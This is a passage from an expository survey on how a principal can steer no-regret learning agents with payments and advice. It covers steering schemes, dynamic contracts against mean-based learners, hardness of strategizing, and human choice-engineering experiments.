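A player now earns at least $\alpha$ more by hunting than by gathering, whatever the partner does. Without the bonus, a player whose partner gathers would earn 2 either way, so two players who always gathered would have no regret.

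Each time a player gathers, it falls at least $\alpha$ further behind a player that always hunts. If its regret is at most $R$, it can gather in at most $R/\alpha$ rounds. The principal pays the bonus in at most $T$ rounds and the extra 2 only when the partner gathers. The average payment to a player is therefore at most

$$\alpha+\frac{2R}{\alpha T}.$$

A large bonus makes the players hunt sooner but costs more once they do. A small one costs little at the target but allows more rounds of gathering, in which the principal may have to pay lone hunters. For a million rounds and a regret of at most 1,000, the bounds are:

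| Bonus | Share of rounds in which a player may gather | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.21 |
| 0.045 | 2.2% | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 0.21 |

The bound on payments is lowest when $\alpha=\sqrt{2R/T}$. If regret grows like $\sqrt T$, the average payment and the share of rounds spent gathering then both shrink like $T^{-1/4}$, and the total payment grows like $T^{3/4}$. Increasing the number of rounds from a million to a hundred million raises the bound on the total payment per player by a factor of about 32, from about 89,000 to 2.8 million.

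The principal can't stop paying once both players hunt, again because it knows only the regret bound. If the offers ended, both players could switch back to gathering simultaneously without adding to their regret.

The scheme works in any game where each player chooses one action per round. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the principal pays each player who follows the target $1+\alpha$ if someone else does not, and $\alpha$ if everyone does. The rate is again $T^{-1/4}$.

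### What a target costs in a single round

The idea of promising money for events that rarely happen comes from *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011), which studies games played once. The paper assumes only that players avoid dominated strategies, those for which some alternative is never worse and sometimes better.

In one example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent that has a provider to itself earns 6 on the fast one and 4 on the slow one. If both choose the same provider, each earns half as much. The principal wants them to choose different providers, so it promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast one, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. Whatever the other does, agent 1 now earns more by choosing the fast provider and agent 2 by choosing the slow one, so they choose different providers and the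 principal pays nothing. This works only if the agents trust the principal to pay.

Monderer and Tennenholtz derive the lowest possible cost of any target $z$:

$$k(z)=\sum_i \max_{x_i}\bigl[U_i(x_i,z_{-i})-U_i(z)\bigr].$$

$U_i$ is player $i$'s own payoff, and $z_{-i}$ is what the target prescribes for the others. The principal must pay each player what that player could gain by unilaterally deviating from the target. The cost is zero exactly when the target is an equilibrium. In the example, getting both agents to use the fast provider costs 2, because each could gain 1 by moving to the slow one. Getting both to use the slow one costs 8. The problem becomes NP-hard when the principal accepts any outcome from a given set, as with reward changes that only have to avoid certain actions.

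The free solution can leave a player indifferent between two actions. This does no harm if players avoid dominated strategies, but no-regret learners may keep choosing the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues therefore add the bonus.

### Games played in stages

In a game such as poker, a strategy specifies what a player would do at every point the player might reach, and most of these points don't come up in any given round. The principal may see complete strategies, for instance if the players are programs it can inspect, or it may see only the path of play.

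If it sees complete strategies, Zhang and colleagues' payment has three parts:

- The first is a bonus for following the target.
- The second compensates the player for what the others did. It is the difference between what the player's strategy would have earned if everyone else had followed the target and what it actually earned.
- The third is an amount that the player cannot influence, which keeps the payment from becoming negative.

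With the compensation, each player faces the same choice as if the others were already at the target. Because the target is an equilibrium, following it is at least as good as any alternative, and the bonus makes it strictly better. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, no payment exceeds 3. The average payment and the distance from the target again shrink like $T^{-1/4}$.

### When the principal sees only the path of play

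The principal can't calculate this compensation if it doesn't know what players would have done at points they never reached. Zhang and colleagues show that, in this case, no fixed cap on payments is high enough to steer players in every game.

The counterexample is a stag hunt with $n$ players. Chance picks one of $n+1$ cases with equal probability. In $n$ of them, one for each player, that player alone chooses between stag and hare, earning 1/2 for hare and nothing for stag. In the remaining case, the players choose one after another, starting with a random player. If a player chooses hare, the round ends and everyone earns nothing. If all choose stag, each earns 1. No player can tell which case it is in.

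If everyone chooses stag, each player earns $1/(n+1)$ on average, twice as much as by choosing hare. But if everyone chooses hare, nobody gains by switching alone. To break up this bad equilibrium, the principal has to make stag worth at least $\tfrac{1}{2}/(n+1)$ more to some player. It has two ways to do so:

- It can pay for stag when the player chooses alone. But these cases keep coming up after everyone has switched to stag, so the payments never end.
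- It can pay a player who opens the group case with stag if the next player chooses hare. This costs nothing once everyone chooses stag. But it happens with a probability of only $1/(n(n+1))$, so the payment has to be at least $n/2$.

The required payment is 5 with 10 players and 50 with 100, so any fixed cap is too low for a game with enough players. A principal that saw complete strategies could avoid this problem by paying a lone chooser for stag only when the others would have chosen hare.

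The principal can still succeed if the cap on payments grows with the number of rounds. If everyone follows the target along the path of play, each player receives the bonus $\alpha$. If someone deviates, each player who did not deviate receives a large payment $P$.

Under this rule, whether following the target is a player's best choice depends on how closely the others already follow it, so the proof must avoid circular reasoning. The large payment makes it rare for two players to leave the target in the same round, which limits the error in each player's incentives to roughly $1/P$. The bonus must be larger than this error.

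We can derive the best size of $P$ if we ignore factors that depend on the game. Let $\varepsilon=R(T)/T$, where $R(T)$ is the regret bound for rewards between 0 and 1.

1. Larger payments widen the range of rewards, so average regret can be as high as $P\varepsilon$.
2. Each departure from the target costs the player about $\alpha$, so departures occur in at most a share $P\varepsilon/\alpha$ of rounds. With $\alpha$ near $1/P$, this is $P^2\varepsilon$.
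3. Each departure can cost the principal $P$, so the average payment is about $1/P+P^3\varepsilon$.

The average payment is lowest when $P$ is about $\varepsilon^{-1/4}$. If regret grows like $\sqrt T$, the results compare as follows:

| What the principal sees | Largest payment | Average payment | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete strategies | Constant | $T^{-1/4}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ |
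| Path of play only | $T^{1/8}$ | $T^{-1/8}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ |

The factors left out here are large. The theorem sets the bonus to $4\sqrt{|Z|}\,\varepsilon^{1/4}$, where $|Z|$ is the number of ways the game can end, and requires this bonus to be at most 1. With ten endings and a regret of $\sqrt T$, the guarantee applies only after about 650 million rounds.

### Targets that need advice

Some equilibria require players to randomise, and payments alone may not be enough to reach them. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two players each choose A or B. Each earns 1 if their choices match and loses 1 if they differ. A third player, who makes no choice, loses 10 whenever the choices match. Among the equilibria, total payoff is highest when both players choose at random with even odds.

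Suppose the two players always play an equilibrium of the game with offers included, and randomise only when every equilibrium requires it. They then have no regret. If their choices match, the third player suffers. They choose differently only if the principal pays for it, because otherwise a player could gain 2 by switching. The principal can also make offers that force the players to randomise, but then it has to pay more than 2 whenever their choices differ. It therefore can't make both the frequency of matches and the payments as low as steering requires.

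The principal can solve this problem by choosing recommendations at random and privately telling each player its own. Following the advice then requires no randomisation by the player, so the earlier payment schemes can target that strategy.

Advice can also improve on equilibria in which players randomise independently. In the example with two service providers, at the equilibrium where both agents randomise, each uses the fast provider 80% of the time and earns 3.6 on average. If the principal instead tosses a coin to decide which agent to send to each provider, each agent earns 5 on average. Neither would gain by disobeying, because the agent sent to the slow provider would get 3 instead of 4 by switching, and the other would get 2 instead of 6.

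Monderer and Tennenholtz had already shown that a device of this kind can bring about any such correlated equilibrium at no cost in a single round. Zhang and colleagues extend steering to Bayes-correlated equilibria, a very broad class in which the principal may also use information that the players lack. The rates stay the same, but the constants grow because the advice adds branches to the game tree.

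### Results in benchmark games

Zhang and colleagues tested the path-only method with advice in four games: three-player poker with a tiny deck, a bargaining game between a smuggler and a sheriff, a small version of Battleship, and a game in which two drivers compete for passengers. The learners used CFR+, a standard no-regret algorithm for poker. The principal made no payments for the first ten rounds.

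The learners moved to the principal's preferred equilibrium in every game. In most cases, a constant cap of 8 or less was enough for them to reach it exactly in a finite number of rounds. A higher cap made this faster but raised the payments.

Zhang and colleagues kept adjusting the bonus according to how far the players still were from the target, rather than using the settings from their theorem, which they call very extreme. The results suggest that the guarantee is far too cautious for ordinary learners, but the tests involved only one learning algorithm and no players that tried to be difficult.

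### Finding the best target along the way

So far the principal has known its target. If it has only an objective, such as the players' total payoff, it can compute the best equilibrium first and then steer. In a large game, computing that equilibrium takes much longer than one update of a learning algorithm, so Zhang and colleagues also let the principal learn its recommendations while it steers.

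The principal runs its own no-regret algorithm over possible plans of advice. It scores each plan by the value of the principal's objective under that plan, divided by a number $\lambda$, minus what the players would have gained by playing as they did instead of following the plan. Subtracting this gain pushes the principal towards plans that the players are willing to follow.

Three main sources of error have to shrink together. Leaving out constants, they are:

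- $\alpha\lambda$, because the bonus distorts the choice of plan;
- $1/\lambda$, because the objective gives players' departures a weight in the score;
- $\varepsilon/\alpha$, because players with some regret can ignore the advice.

The product of the three is $\varepsilon$ whatever the principal chooses, so at least one of them is no smaller than $\varepsilon^{1/3}$. Setting all three equal gives a rate of $T^{-1/6}$ for the average payment, the distance from obedience and the loss in the principal's objective. Halving these bounds takes 64 times as many rounds, compared with 16 times when the target is known.

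Unlike computing the target first, this method works even if the principal doesn't know which alternatives the players are considering, because it responds only to the ones they try.

### Steering players whose payoffs are unknown

All these schemes rely on knowing the players' payoffs. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes this assumption for games in which each player chooses one action per round.

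Raising an offer until the agent changes its choice can fail to measure a learner's preference, because the learner's behaviour depends on everything that has happened so far. If it has earned much more than any fixed action would have, it can ignore new offers for a long time before it has any regret.

The principal repeatedly lowers the offer for whatever the agent chooses and raises the others, keeping the sum constant. Suppose action A is worth 0.3 more to the agent than action B, and both offers start at 1. The agent chooses A, so the offer for A falls and the offer for B rises. The two actions are equally good to the agent when the offers are 0.85 for A and 1.15 for B. The average offers approach these values, and the difference between the averages approaches the 0.3 that the principal wanted to learn. In effect, the two play a game in which the principal tries to minimise the agent's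 total reward and the agent tries to maximise it. When two no-regret learners play such a game, their average choices approach an equilibrium.

With several players, the principal studies one at a time. It signals to each of the others which action to take and pays them 2 for complying. The player under study also gets its own signal. The method assumes that players have low regret for each signal separately. The number of rounds needed for a precision of $\varepsilon$ grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, and no method can do fundamentally better.

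Zhang, Chen and colleagues also change the principal's goal to maximising its own gain minus payments, so it may keep paying if the outcome is worth the money. A principal that gains 10 per round when both agents use the fast provider, and nothing otherwise, does best to pay the necessary 2 and keep 8. With advice alone, it could get both agents to use the fast provider in at most two thirds of rounds, for an average gain of about 6.7. After learning the payoffs, their principal comes within about $T^{-1/4}$ of the best net gain that any equilibrium with payments allows. They also prove that against some no-regret learners, no principal can do noticeably better in the long run, even if it knows the payoffs from the start.

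The March 2026 version of Zhang and colleagues' paper on steering still lists as open the problem of finding the best target during a game played in stages when the principal sees only the path of play. Yorulmaz and Başar solved it in November 2026, without assuming that the principal knows the payoffs. Their principal alternates between learning payoffs and steering, and tells the players when a new test begins. The players must start afresh for each test and later resume the steering phase where they left off. This keeps earlier play from interfering, but many learners carry habits from one situation to the next, and Yorulmaz and Başar leave weakening the assumption to future work.

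In the simulated stag hunt, the players began to follow the advice after the first few updates. The outcome improved much more slowly because the advice was nearly random at first and only gradually concentrated on joint hunting.

### Targets that are not equilibria

Average payments can shrink to zero only because the players have no reason to leave the target once they reach it. In *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025) show that a principal that may choose any combination of actions as its target sometimes has to pay a constant amount per round forever.

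In their game, two players decide whether to invest, and the principal wants both to do so. Not investing pays 0. Investing alone pays $z$, and investing together pays $z+y$, where $y$ depends on whether conditions are good or bad. Only the principal sees the conditions, and it can send the players a public signal about them.

Suppose $z=1$, and $y$ is 1 in good conditions and −5 in bad ones, which are equally likely. Joint investment then pays 2 or −4, an average of −1, so a player whose partner invests does better by staying out. If both players invested almost always and the principal paid them less than 1 each per round on average, their regret would grow in proportion to time. The principal therefore has to keep paying each of them at least 1 per round. Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula gives the same amount.

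Signals do not help in this example. If the principal reveals the conditions, the players invest without payment in good times but demand 4 in bad times, an average of 2 per round. No other signal can bring the cost below 1, because joint investment loses each player 1 on average and the payments must cover at least that loss.

Yorulmaz and colleagues choose a constant payment that makes investing profitable even in bad conditions. In the example, the payment must exceed 4 per round, although slightly more than 1 would be enough if the signals revealed nothing. In return, the players reach the target faster because the advantage of investing no longer shrinks over time. The share of rounds with other outcomes falls like $T^{-1/2}$ instead of $T^{-1/4}$.

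Adding a step before the first round speeds this up further. The principal announces how its signals will depend on the conditions. The players then work out their best joint response and start learning from there instead of from even odds. This improves the guarantee by a constant factor. For example, if a player begins by investing with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, the bound on its regret, which holds with 95% probability, falls by about 28%. But the players must solve a game before they start, which no-regret learners otherwise don't need to do.

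In simulations of two games, each run 50 times, players with this head start reached joint investment sooner. But in both games the signals carried no information about the conditions, and investing was profitable on average without payments, whatever the partner did. No-regret learners would have ended up investing anyway, so the simulations test whether the head start helps, but not whether constant payments are needed.

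## Contracts that change over time against a learning agent

The steering schemes above pay players for actions the principal can see. An employer often sees only whether a project succeeds, not how hard the worker tried. It may also want the highest profit (the value of the results minus the pay) rather than any particular behaviour. In *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024) work out what such a principal should offer an agent that learns from experience.

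In their model, action $i$ costs the agent $c_i$ and produces an outcome worth $R_i$ to the principal on average. The principal offers a contract that lists a nonnegative payment for each possible outcome. A linear contract pays the agent a fixed share $\alpha$ of the outcome's value, so on average the agent earns $\alpha R_i-c_i$ and the principal keeps $(1-\alpha)R_i$. If a project can only succeed or fail, the principal needs only linear contracts.

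Their main example has three actions, and a success is worth 1.

| Action | Cost to the agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The agent prefers action 2 to action 1 if its share is above 1/3, and action 3 to action 2 if its share is above 2/3. A principal that always offers the same contract should set the share just over one of these thresholds, since paying more is wasteful. With a share of 1/3, the project succeeds half the time and the principal keeps 2/3 of each success, so it earns 1/3 per round on average. With a share of 2/3, the project always succeeds and the principal keeps 1/3. Both contracts earn 1/3 per round, and no other fixed contract earns more.

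### Working for nothing

A principal can beat this if the agent chooses by adding up what each action would have earned so far. Let $\sigma_t(a)$ be that total for action $a$ before round $t$. A learner is $\gamma$-mean-based if

$$\Pr[a_t=a]\le\gamma\quad\text{whenever}\quad\sigma_t(a)<\sigma_t(a')-\gamma T\ \text{ for some action } a'.$$

The learner rarely takes an action whose total payoff is clearly below the best action's. It is mean-based if $\gamma$ goes to zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows. Several standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based, including Hedge when its learning rate is suited to $T$.

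Suppose the relationship lasts 1,200 rounds. The principal offers slightly more than 2/3 for the first 600 rounds and nothing for the rest. If we ignore the small excess over 2/3, the totals change as follows:

| After round | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 900 | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0 | −200 |

The small excess keeps action 3 ahead for the first 600 rounds, and the principal earns 1/3 per round. Once the pay stops, the total for action 3 falls by 1/2 per round and the total for action 2 by only 1/6, so the agent switches to action 2. The agent now loses 1/6 per round but stays with action 2 because its total is still above the total for doing nothing. The principal gets a success every other round without paying, and the total for action 2 falls to the total for doing nothing just as the relationship ends.

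The principal earns 200 in the first half and 300 in the second. This averages 5/12 per round, 25% more than the best fixed contract yields. The agent gains 100 in the first half and loses 100 in the second. Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract because the agent falls from higher to lower actions once the pay stops.

The table describes a learner that reacts sharply to its totals, while a real one shifts gradually. Durmann and Kleber (2026), in *Mean-based algorithms*, prove a limit on how sharply a learner can react if it sees only the payoffs of the actions it takes and does not know the horizon. Its $\gamma$ cannot shrink faster than $1/\sqrt t$, up to a constant factor, which is on the order of 0.01 after 10,000 rounds. The gradual shift matters less as the relationship gets longer.

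### Why two phases are enough

After $t$ rounds, the total for action $i$ is $t(\bar\alpha R_i-c_i)$, where $\bar\alpha$ is the average share offered so far. A mean-based agent therefore behaves as if the principal were offering the average of all its contracts to date. In the example, this average stays at 2/3 until round 600 and then falls, reaching 1/3 in round 1,200.

Guruganesh and colleagues prove that no sequence of linear contracts does better than the best free-fall contract against mean-based agents in general, apart from a loss per round that vanishes as $T$ grows. Their argument takes an arbitrary sequence and improves it step by step:

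1. While the agent keeps taking one action, only the average share over that period matters. The principal can offer that average throughout.
2. If the agent is indifferent between two actions, a tiny increase in its share gets it to take the more productive one. After these two changes, the agent never moves up to a more productive action. It starts at its highest action and only moves down.
3. Suppose the principal still pays something on the way down. It can offer the same shares earlier instead, which keeps the agent on the previous, more productive action for longer, and then offer nothing. The average share at the end is unchanged, and the principal's profit is higher.

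The best contract of this form is easy to compute. The paid phase offers a share equal to one of the thresholds between actions, and the unpaid phase ends when the average share falls to the same or a lower threshold. With $n$ actions, there are about $n^2/2$ pairs of thresholds to compare. The fraction of time spent in the paid phase is the final threshold divided by the initial one, which is $(1/3)/(2/3)=1/2$ in the example.

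The result also holds if the principal starts from any list of payments, linear or not, and only scales the whole list up or down. It fails if the principal can change the payments relative to one another. A computer search found a problem with four actions and four outcomes in which free-fall contracts earn at most 0.753 per round, while another sequence earns at least 0.764. Guruganesh and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can find the best sequence in this general case.

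### Learners that hold the principal to its best fixed contract

The agent in the three-action example has almost no regret, because no single action would have earned it more than zero over the 1,200 rounds. But its swap regret is large, because it would have avoided the whole loss of 100 if it had done nothing each time it took action 2. A no-swap-regret learner is one whose swap regret, divided by $T$, goes to zero.

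*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains that this learner is harder to exploit because it records payoffs separately for the rounds in which it took each action, so it starts collecting fresh data after a switch. In the example, its record for action 2 would start only when the pay stopped. The agent would therefore see a loss of 1/6 per round from the beginning of that record and would soon stop working.

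Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, turn this into a general limit. Let $V$ be the most the principal can earn per round by committing to one fixed strategy, possibly a random one, when the agent responds optimally. Economists call this the Stackelberg value, and here it is the profit from the best fixed contract. Against a no-swap-regret learner, the principal earns at most $VT$ plus an amount that grows more slowly than $T$. This holds for every finite game between two players, even if the principal reacts to everything the agent does. The proof runs as follows:

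1. Sort the rounds by the agent's action, and average the principal's moves within each group.
2. If the agent's action in some group is not a best response to that average, the agent could have gained a fixed amount per round by replacing it. Low swap regret means that such groups contain only a vanishing share of the rounds.
3. In every other group, the agent's action is a best response to the principal's average move. The principal could have committed to that average, so it earned no more than $V$ per round there.

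This argument does not work with ordinary regret, which compares the agent's choices only with taking the same action in every round. In the three-action example, the principal's average contract over the whole run is a share of 1/3, and action 2 is a best response to it. But the agent took action 3 while the pay was high and action 2 while it was zero.

The principal can also guarantee itself close to $V$ against any no-regret learner by keeping to a strategy near the best fixed one, provided none of the agent's actions is redundant. Deng and colleagues show that it cannot do noticeably better if the agent has only two actions, because low regret then implies low swap regret. The same is true if the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount. They also construct a game in which the agent has three actions and the principal earns an average of 1 from a mean-based learner, although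 $V$ is 0. The principal does this by playing one move for the first half of the game and another for the second half.

Lin and Chen (2024) show in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* that if the agent's average swap regret is $s$, the most the principal can guarantee itself is between $V - O(\sqrt{s})$ and $V + O(s)$. For $s = 0.0001$, that range runs from 0.01 below $V$ to 0.0001 above it, up to constant factors.

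Those factors can be large. In a game that Hartline describes, the agent loses only a small amount $\epsilon$ by doing what the principal wants, and an average regret of $r$ lets the principal gain up to $r/\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001, a regret of 0.0005 allows a gain of up to 0.5 per round. When two actions have nearly equal payoffs, the agent may therefore need a very long time to get its swap regret low enough to prevent such gains.

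The limit also holds only if the agent has no private information. In an auction, the buyer usually knows its own valuation and the seller does not. The seller can then sometimes do much better than $V$, even against a no-swap-regret buyer.

### Exploitation or a shared gain

Whether the agent in the three-action example loses anything depends on the fixed contract it would otherwise have had. The principal would earn the same from a fixed share of 2/3, which would give the agent 1/6 per round, as from a fixed share of 1/3, which would give the agent nothing. Guruganesh and colleagues use the 2/3 share for comparison and conclude that the principal's extra profit comes entirely at the agent's expense.

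The agent can also gain from a changing contract. Over the whole run, it earns about as much as it would if the principal had offered the average contract in every round, so it does better than under the principal's best fixed contract whenever the average share is higher than the share in that contract. This happens in the following problem.

| Action | Cost to the agent | Chance of success | Share at which the agent switches to it |
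|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

The best fixed contract offers the agent a share of just over 0.1, which earns the principal 0.27 per round and the agent almost nothing. The best free-fall contract offers a share of 0.75 for the first two thirds of the time and nothing afterwards, so the average share ends at 0.5. The agent takes action 4 while it is paid and action 3 afterwards. The principal earns 0.317 per round and the agent 0.12.

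Guruganesh and colleagues construct problems with $n$ actions in which the best changing contract multiplies the two sides' combined payoff by a factor of order $n$ and the agent's own payoff by a factor of order $\log n$. The effect persists under small changes to the costs and rewards.

In such problems, the agent would do worse with a more sophisticated algorithm. If it had no swap regret, the principal could do no better than the best fixed contract, under which the agent in the four-action example earns almost nothing. Guruganesh and colleagues therefore call the exploitation "apparent" and suggest that an agent may benefit from committing to a mean-based algorithm. They contrast this with auctions, where the seller can take the entire gain from trade when the buyer is mean-based.

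By the standard of Ratliff and colleagues, the agent is aligned only in the paid phase. In the unpaid phase, its best action under the current contract is to do nothing, yet it keeps working. In the four-action example, it would have averaged 0.163 instead of 0.12 if it had stopped working when the pay stopped. But a principal that expected this would not have offered 0.75. The agent's slow reaction has the same effect as a promise to do some unpaid work later in return for high pay now.

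This benefits the agent only in some problems, and the agent in the model does not choose it knowingly. In the three-action example, the same slow reaction makes it lose everything it had earned. Its low regret still keeps its average payoff from falling noticeably below zero, because it could always have done nothing.

### When the principal does not know the end date

The principal has to stop paying at the right moment. In the three-action example, a principal that plans for 1,200 rounds earns no more than it would under the best fixed contract if the relationship ends after round 600. If the relationship lasts longer than 1,200 rounds, the agent stops working unless the principal pays again. The principal can return to paying a share of just over 1/3 and earn 1/3 per round from then on. It stays 100 ahead of the fixed contract, but after 12,000 rounds this lead is only 2.5% of what the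 fixed contract would have earned it.

Guruganesh and colleagues ask how large a lead the principal can guarantee if the relationship may end at any time between round $T$ and round $\gamma T$. (This $\gamma$ is unrelated to the one in the definition of a mean-based learner.) They require the principal's expected profit to be at least $1+\varepsilon$ times that of the best fixed linear contract at every possible end date. For every $\varepsilon>0$, there is a $\gamma$ beyond which no principal can achieve this, even if it randomises. The proof shows that this happens at the latest when

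$$\gamma>e^{K/\varepsilon},$$

where $K$ depends on the costs and rewards. In the three-action example, $K$ is 1/2. A lead of 20% is then impossible if the latest end date is more than about 12 times the earliest, and a lead of 10% is impossible if it is more than about 148 times the earliest. The true limits may be lower.

This is because the principal makes its extra profit by letting the average share fall. To stay ahead by a constant percentage, the principal needs more and more extra profit over time, so the average has to keep falling. But the average can't fall below zero, and the agent stops doing anything useful before the average reaches zero.

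If a changing contract beats the best fixed one when the end date is known, then the principal can still guarantee some positive lead when the end date is uncertain, for every $\gamma$. It may have to choose at random between plans made for different end dates. The lead that Guruganesh and colleagues prove shrinks as a power of $1/\gamma$.

### Computing the best sequence in other games

Contracts that the principal only scales up or down are easy to optimise because the agent's behaviour depends on one number, the average share. In a general game, the principal must track the totals for all the agent's actions. Deng and colleagues describe this task as steering a point through a space with one dimension per action. In each region of the space, a different action has the highest total, and the learner takes that action. They left open how to find the best path.

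Two later papers prove that no fast method works for all games unless P = NP: *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026). The principal knows both players' payoffs and the learner's rule, so the difficulty does not come from hidden preferences, as it did for the retailer.

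| | Assos and colleagues | Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | Hedge with learning rate $T^{-(1-a)}$, for any fixed $a$ with $0<a\le1$ | Any fixed mean-based rule whose $\gamma$ shrinks faster than $T^{-\zeta}$, for a fixed $\zeta$ with $0<\zeta<b/2$ |
| What the principal may play | One action per round | A random mixture of actions in each round |
| Actions per player | At most $T^b$, for any fixed $b$ with $0<b\le1$ | The same |
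| Problem used in the proof | Travelling salesman with distances of 1 and 2 | Independent set |

In both cases, there is a constant $c>0$ such that no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in $T$ can always find a sequence within $cT$ of the best sequence of single actions. The principal must therefore accept a loss per round that does not shrink to zero as the game gets longer. Assos and colleagues' result was much stronger than an earlier one, which only ruled out getting within a constant of the optimal total over the whole game. That earlier result assumed a learner that always takes the action with the highest total payoff so far, a rule that does not guarantee low regret.

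Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis's proof encodes a hard problem in the learner's memory. An independent set is a set of points in a network with no links between them, and it is NP-hard even to distinguish networks with a large independent set from those with only very small ones. In their game, the principal can "activate" a point, which raises the total of a learner action associated with that point. It can then "harvest" the point, which earns a reward while the learner takes that action but also lowers the action's total. If the principal activates two linked points, another learner action that earns the principal nothing can have the highest total. The principal can therefore earn a lot only by finding a large independent set. Mixing actions doesn't help, because a good solution to the problem can still be recovered from how often the principal plays each action.

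Their result covers Hedge and several other standard algorithms with suitable learning rates. It requires the learner's probability of choosing each action to be a fixed function of past payoffs, but the choice itself can be random.

The problem is easy in zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In each round, the principal only needs to compute the learner's current probabilities and choose the best action against them. This earns at least the value of the game per round, which is the most the principal can guarantee against any opponent. No sequence of actions can earn more than that value over all rounds plus the learner's regret bound. With Hedge, two learner actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the earlier bound therefore implies that this rule earns at most about 59 less than perfect planning over 10,000 rounds.

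Some planning can still help, because a learner that adjusts slowly leaves a small surplus above the value of the game. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) shows how a principal can collect this surplus by mixing actions. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis obtain surpluses of the same order by playing single actions in a carefully chosen sequence.

Assos and colleagues cite other easy cases from earlier research, including games against Hedge in which each player has only two actions and games against learners with a small, bounded memory.

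Both hardness results concern specially constructed games in which the number of actions grows with the number of rounds. They do not rule out a fast method for a small game repeated for a very long time. They also do not cover contracts, in which the principal's choice affects the two sides' payoffs in a much more restricted way. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether the problem stays hard after small random changes to the payoffs.

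## Experiments with human learners

The learners in the previous sections follow a known algorithm or at least keep their regret low. People may do neither, so researchers have tested incentive sequences on them. Most of this work uses one simple task, which *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) set for an academic competition.

A participant makes 100 choices between two options and tries to collect as many rewards as possible. In each round, the principal assigns a reward to one option, both or neither. Its goal is to get the participant to choose one of the options, the target, as often as possible. Over the 100 rounds, it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each option. All rewards are the same size, so the principal controls only their timing.

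Unlike the principals described so far, this one does not announce its offers. After each choice, participants learn only whether the option they chose carried a reward. The principal can therefore assign the other option's rewards to rounds in which participants will probably choose the target. If a participant has an 80% chance of choosing the target in a round, they have only a 20% chance of finding a reward on the other option. A principal that used all 25 of that option's rewards in such rounds would expect the participant to find five.

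### Optimising for the wrong model

There are about $6\times10^{46}$ ways to fix the rewards in advance. An intuitive schedule puts the target's rewards in the first 25 rounds and the other option's in the last 25, because first impressions tend to last. Dan and Loewenstein tested this schedule on a simulated Q-learner, along with schedules they had optimised by computer. Some of the optimised schedules were fixed in advance, while in others a neural network set each round's rewards based on the agent's earlier choices and rewards.

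| Schedule | Share of choices that went to the target |
|---|---|
| Common sense, fixed | 55% |
| Optimised for Q-learning, fixed | 64% |
| Optimised for Q-learning, adaptive | 70% |
| Optimised for CATIE, fixed | 53% |
| Optimised for CATIE, adaptive | 52% |

CATIE is a different model of how people choose, so in the last two rows the principal has the wrong model of the agent. The fixed schedule's advantage over an even split falls from 14 percentage points to 3, which is less than common sense achieves. Watching the agent doesn't help, because the principal still uses the wrong model to predict how the agent will respond.

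Dan and Loewenstein see this sensitivity as a new way to compare models of human learning. If schedules work well only when the model behind them is accurate, the model whose schedules steer people best is probably the closest to how people learn, at least in this task. The comparison also avoids having to decide how much to penalise a model for being complicated, a standard difficulty in statistics.

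### The competition

Teams could base their schedules on a quantitative model, which Dan and Loewenstein call choice engineering, or on psychological principles, which is known as choice architecture. They could submit fixed schedules or programs that reacted to each choice. The organisers recruited 3,521 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and gave each person a single schedule. They assigned more participants to schedules that were doing well, which made the comparison between the best ones more precise.

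*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) concludes that choice engineering was the most successful approach. According to Hebrew University's statement on the results, *Beyond intuition* (2025), the most effective schedule used CATIE and did significantly better than schedules based on Q-learning or on intuition alone. CATIE had been the wrong model in the 2019 simulations only because the simulated agent was a Q-learner.

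The name stands for contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration. The contingent average is an important difference from Q-learning, which keeps one running estimate for each option. The agent instead recalls earlier occasions that followed the same recent outcomes and averages each option's rewards on those occasions.

Suppose an option pays on every third choice. A Q-learner lowers its estimate after each of the two unrewarded choices, so the estimate is lowest just before the next reward. An agent that uses contingent averages has recorded that a reward always followed two unrewarded choices, so it chooses the option again. The other parts of the model make the agent follow recent trends in payoffs, repeat its last choice out of habit and sometimes choose at random.

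CATIE came out of research on a pattern that standard learning models fail to predict. *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (2017) reports that after a rare success with a risky option, people are fairly likely to choose it again in the next round, but much less likely in the round after that. The probability then rises for about 15 rounds before it falls again. In a simple Q-learner, the effect of a success is strongest at first and then fades. The proposed explanation is that people look for patterns and tend to change their choice after a surprise. They also avoid an option that has disappointed them, so they don't find out if it gets better.

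### RaCaS

The schedule with the largest effect in the competition was RaCaS ("regularity as carrot and stick"), an adaptive program that tries to exploit people's liking for patterns they can predict. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe it in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. *Behind RaCaS* traces the idea to informal tests of fixed schedules on colleagues, who kept saying they had worked out the logic.

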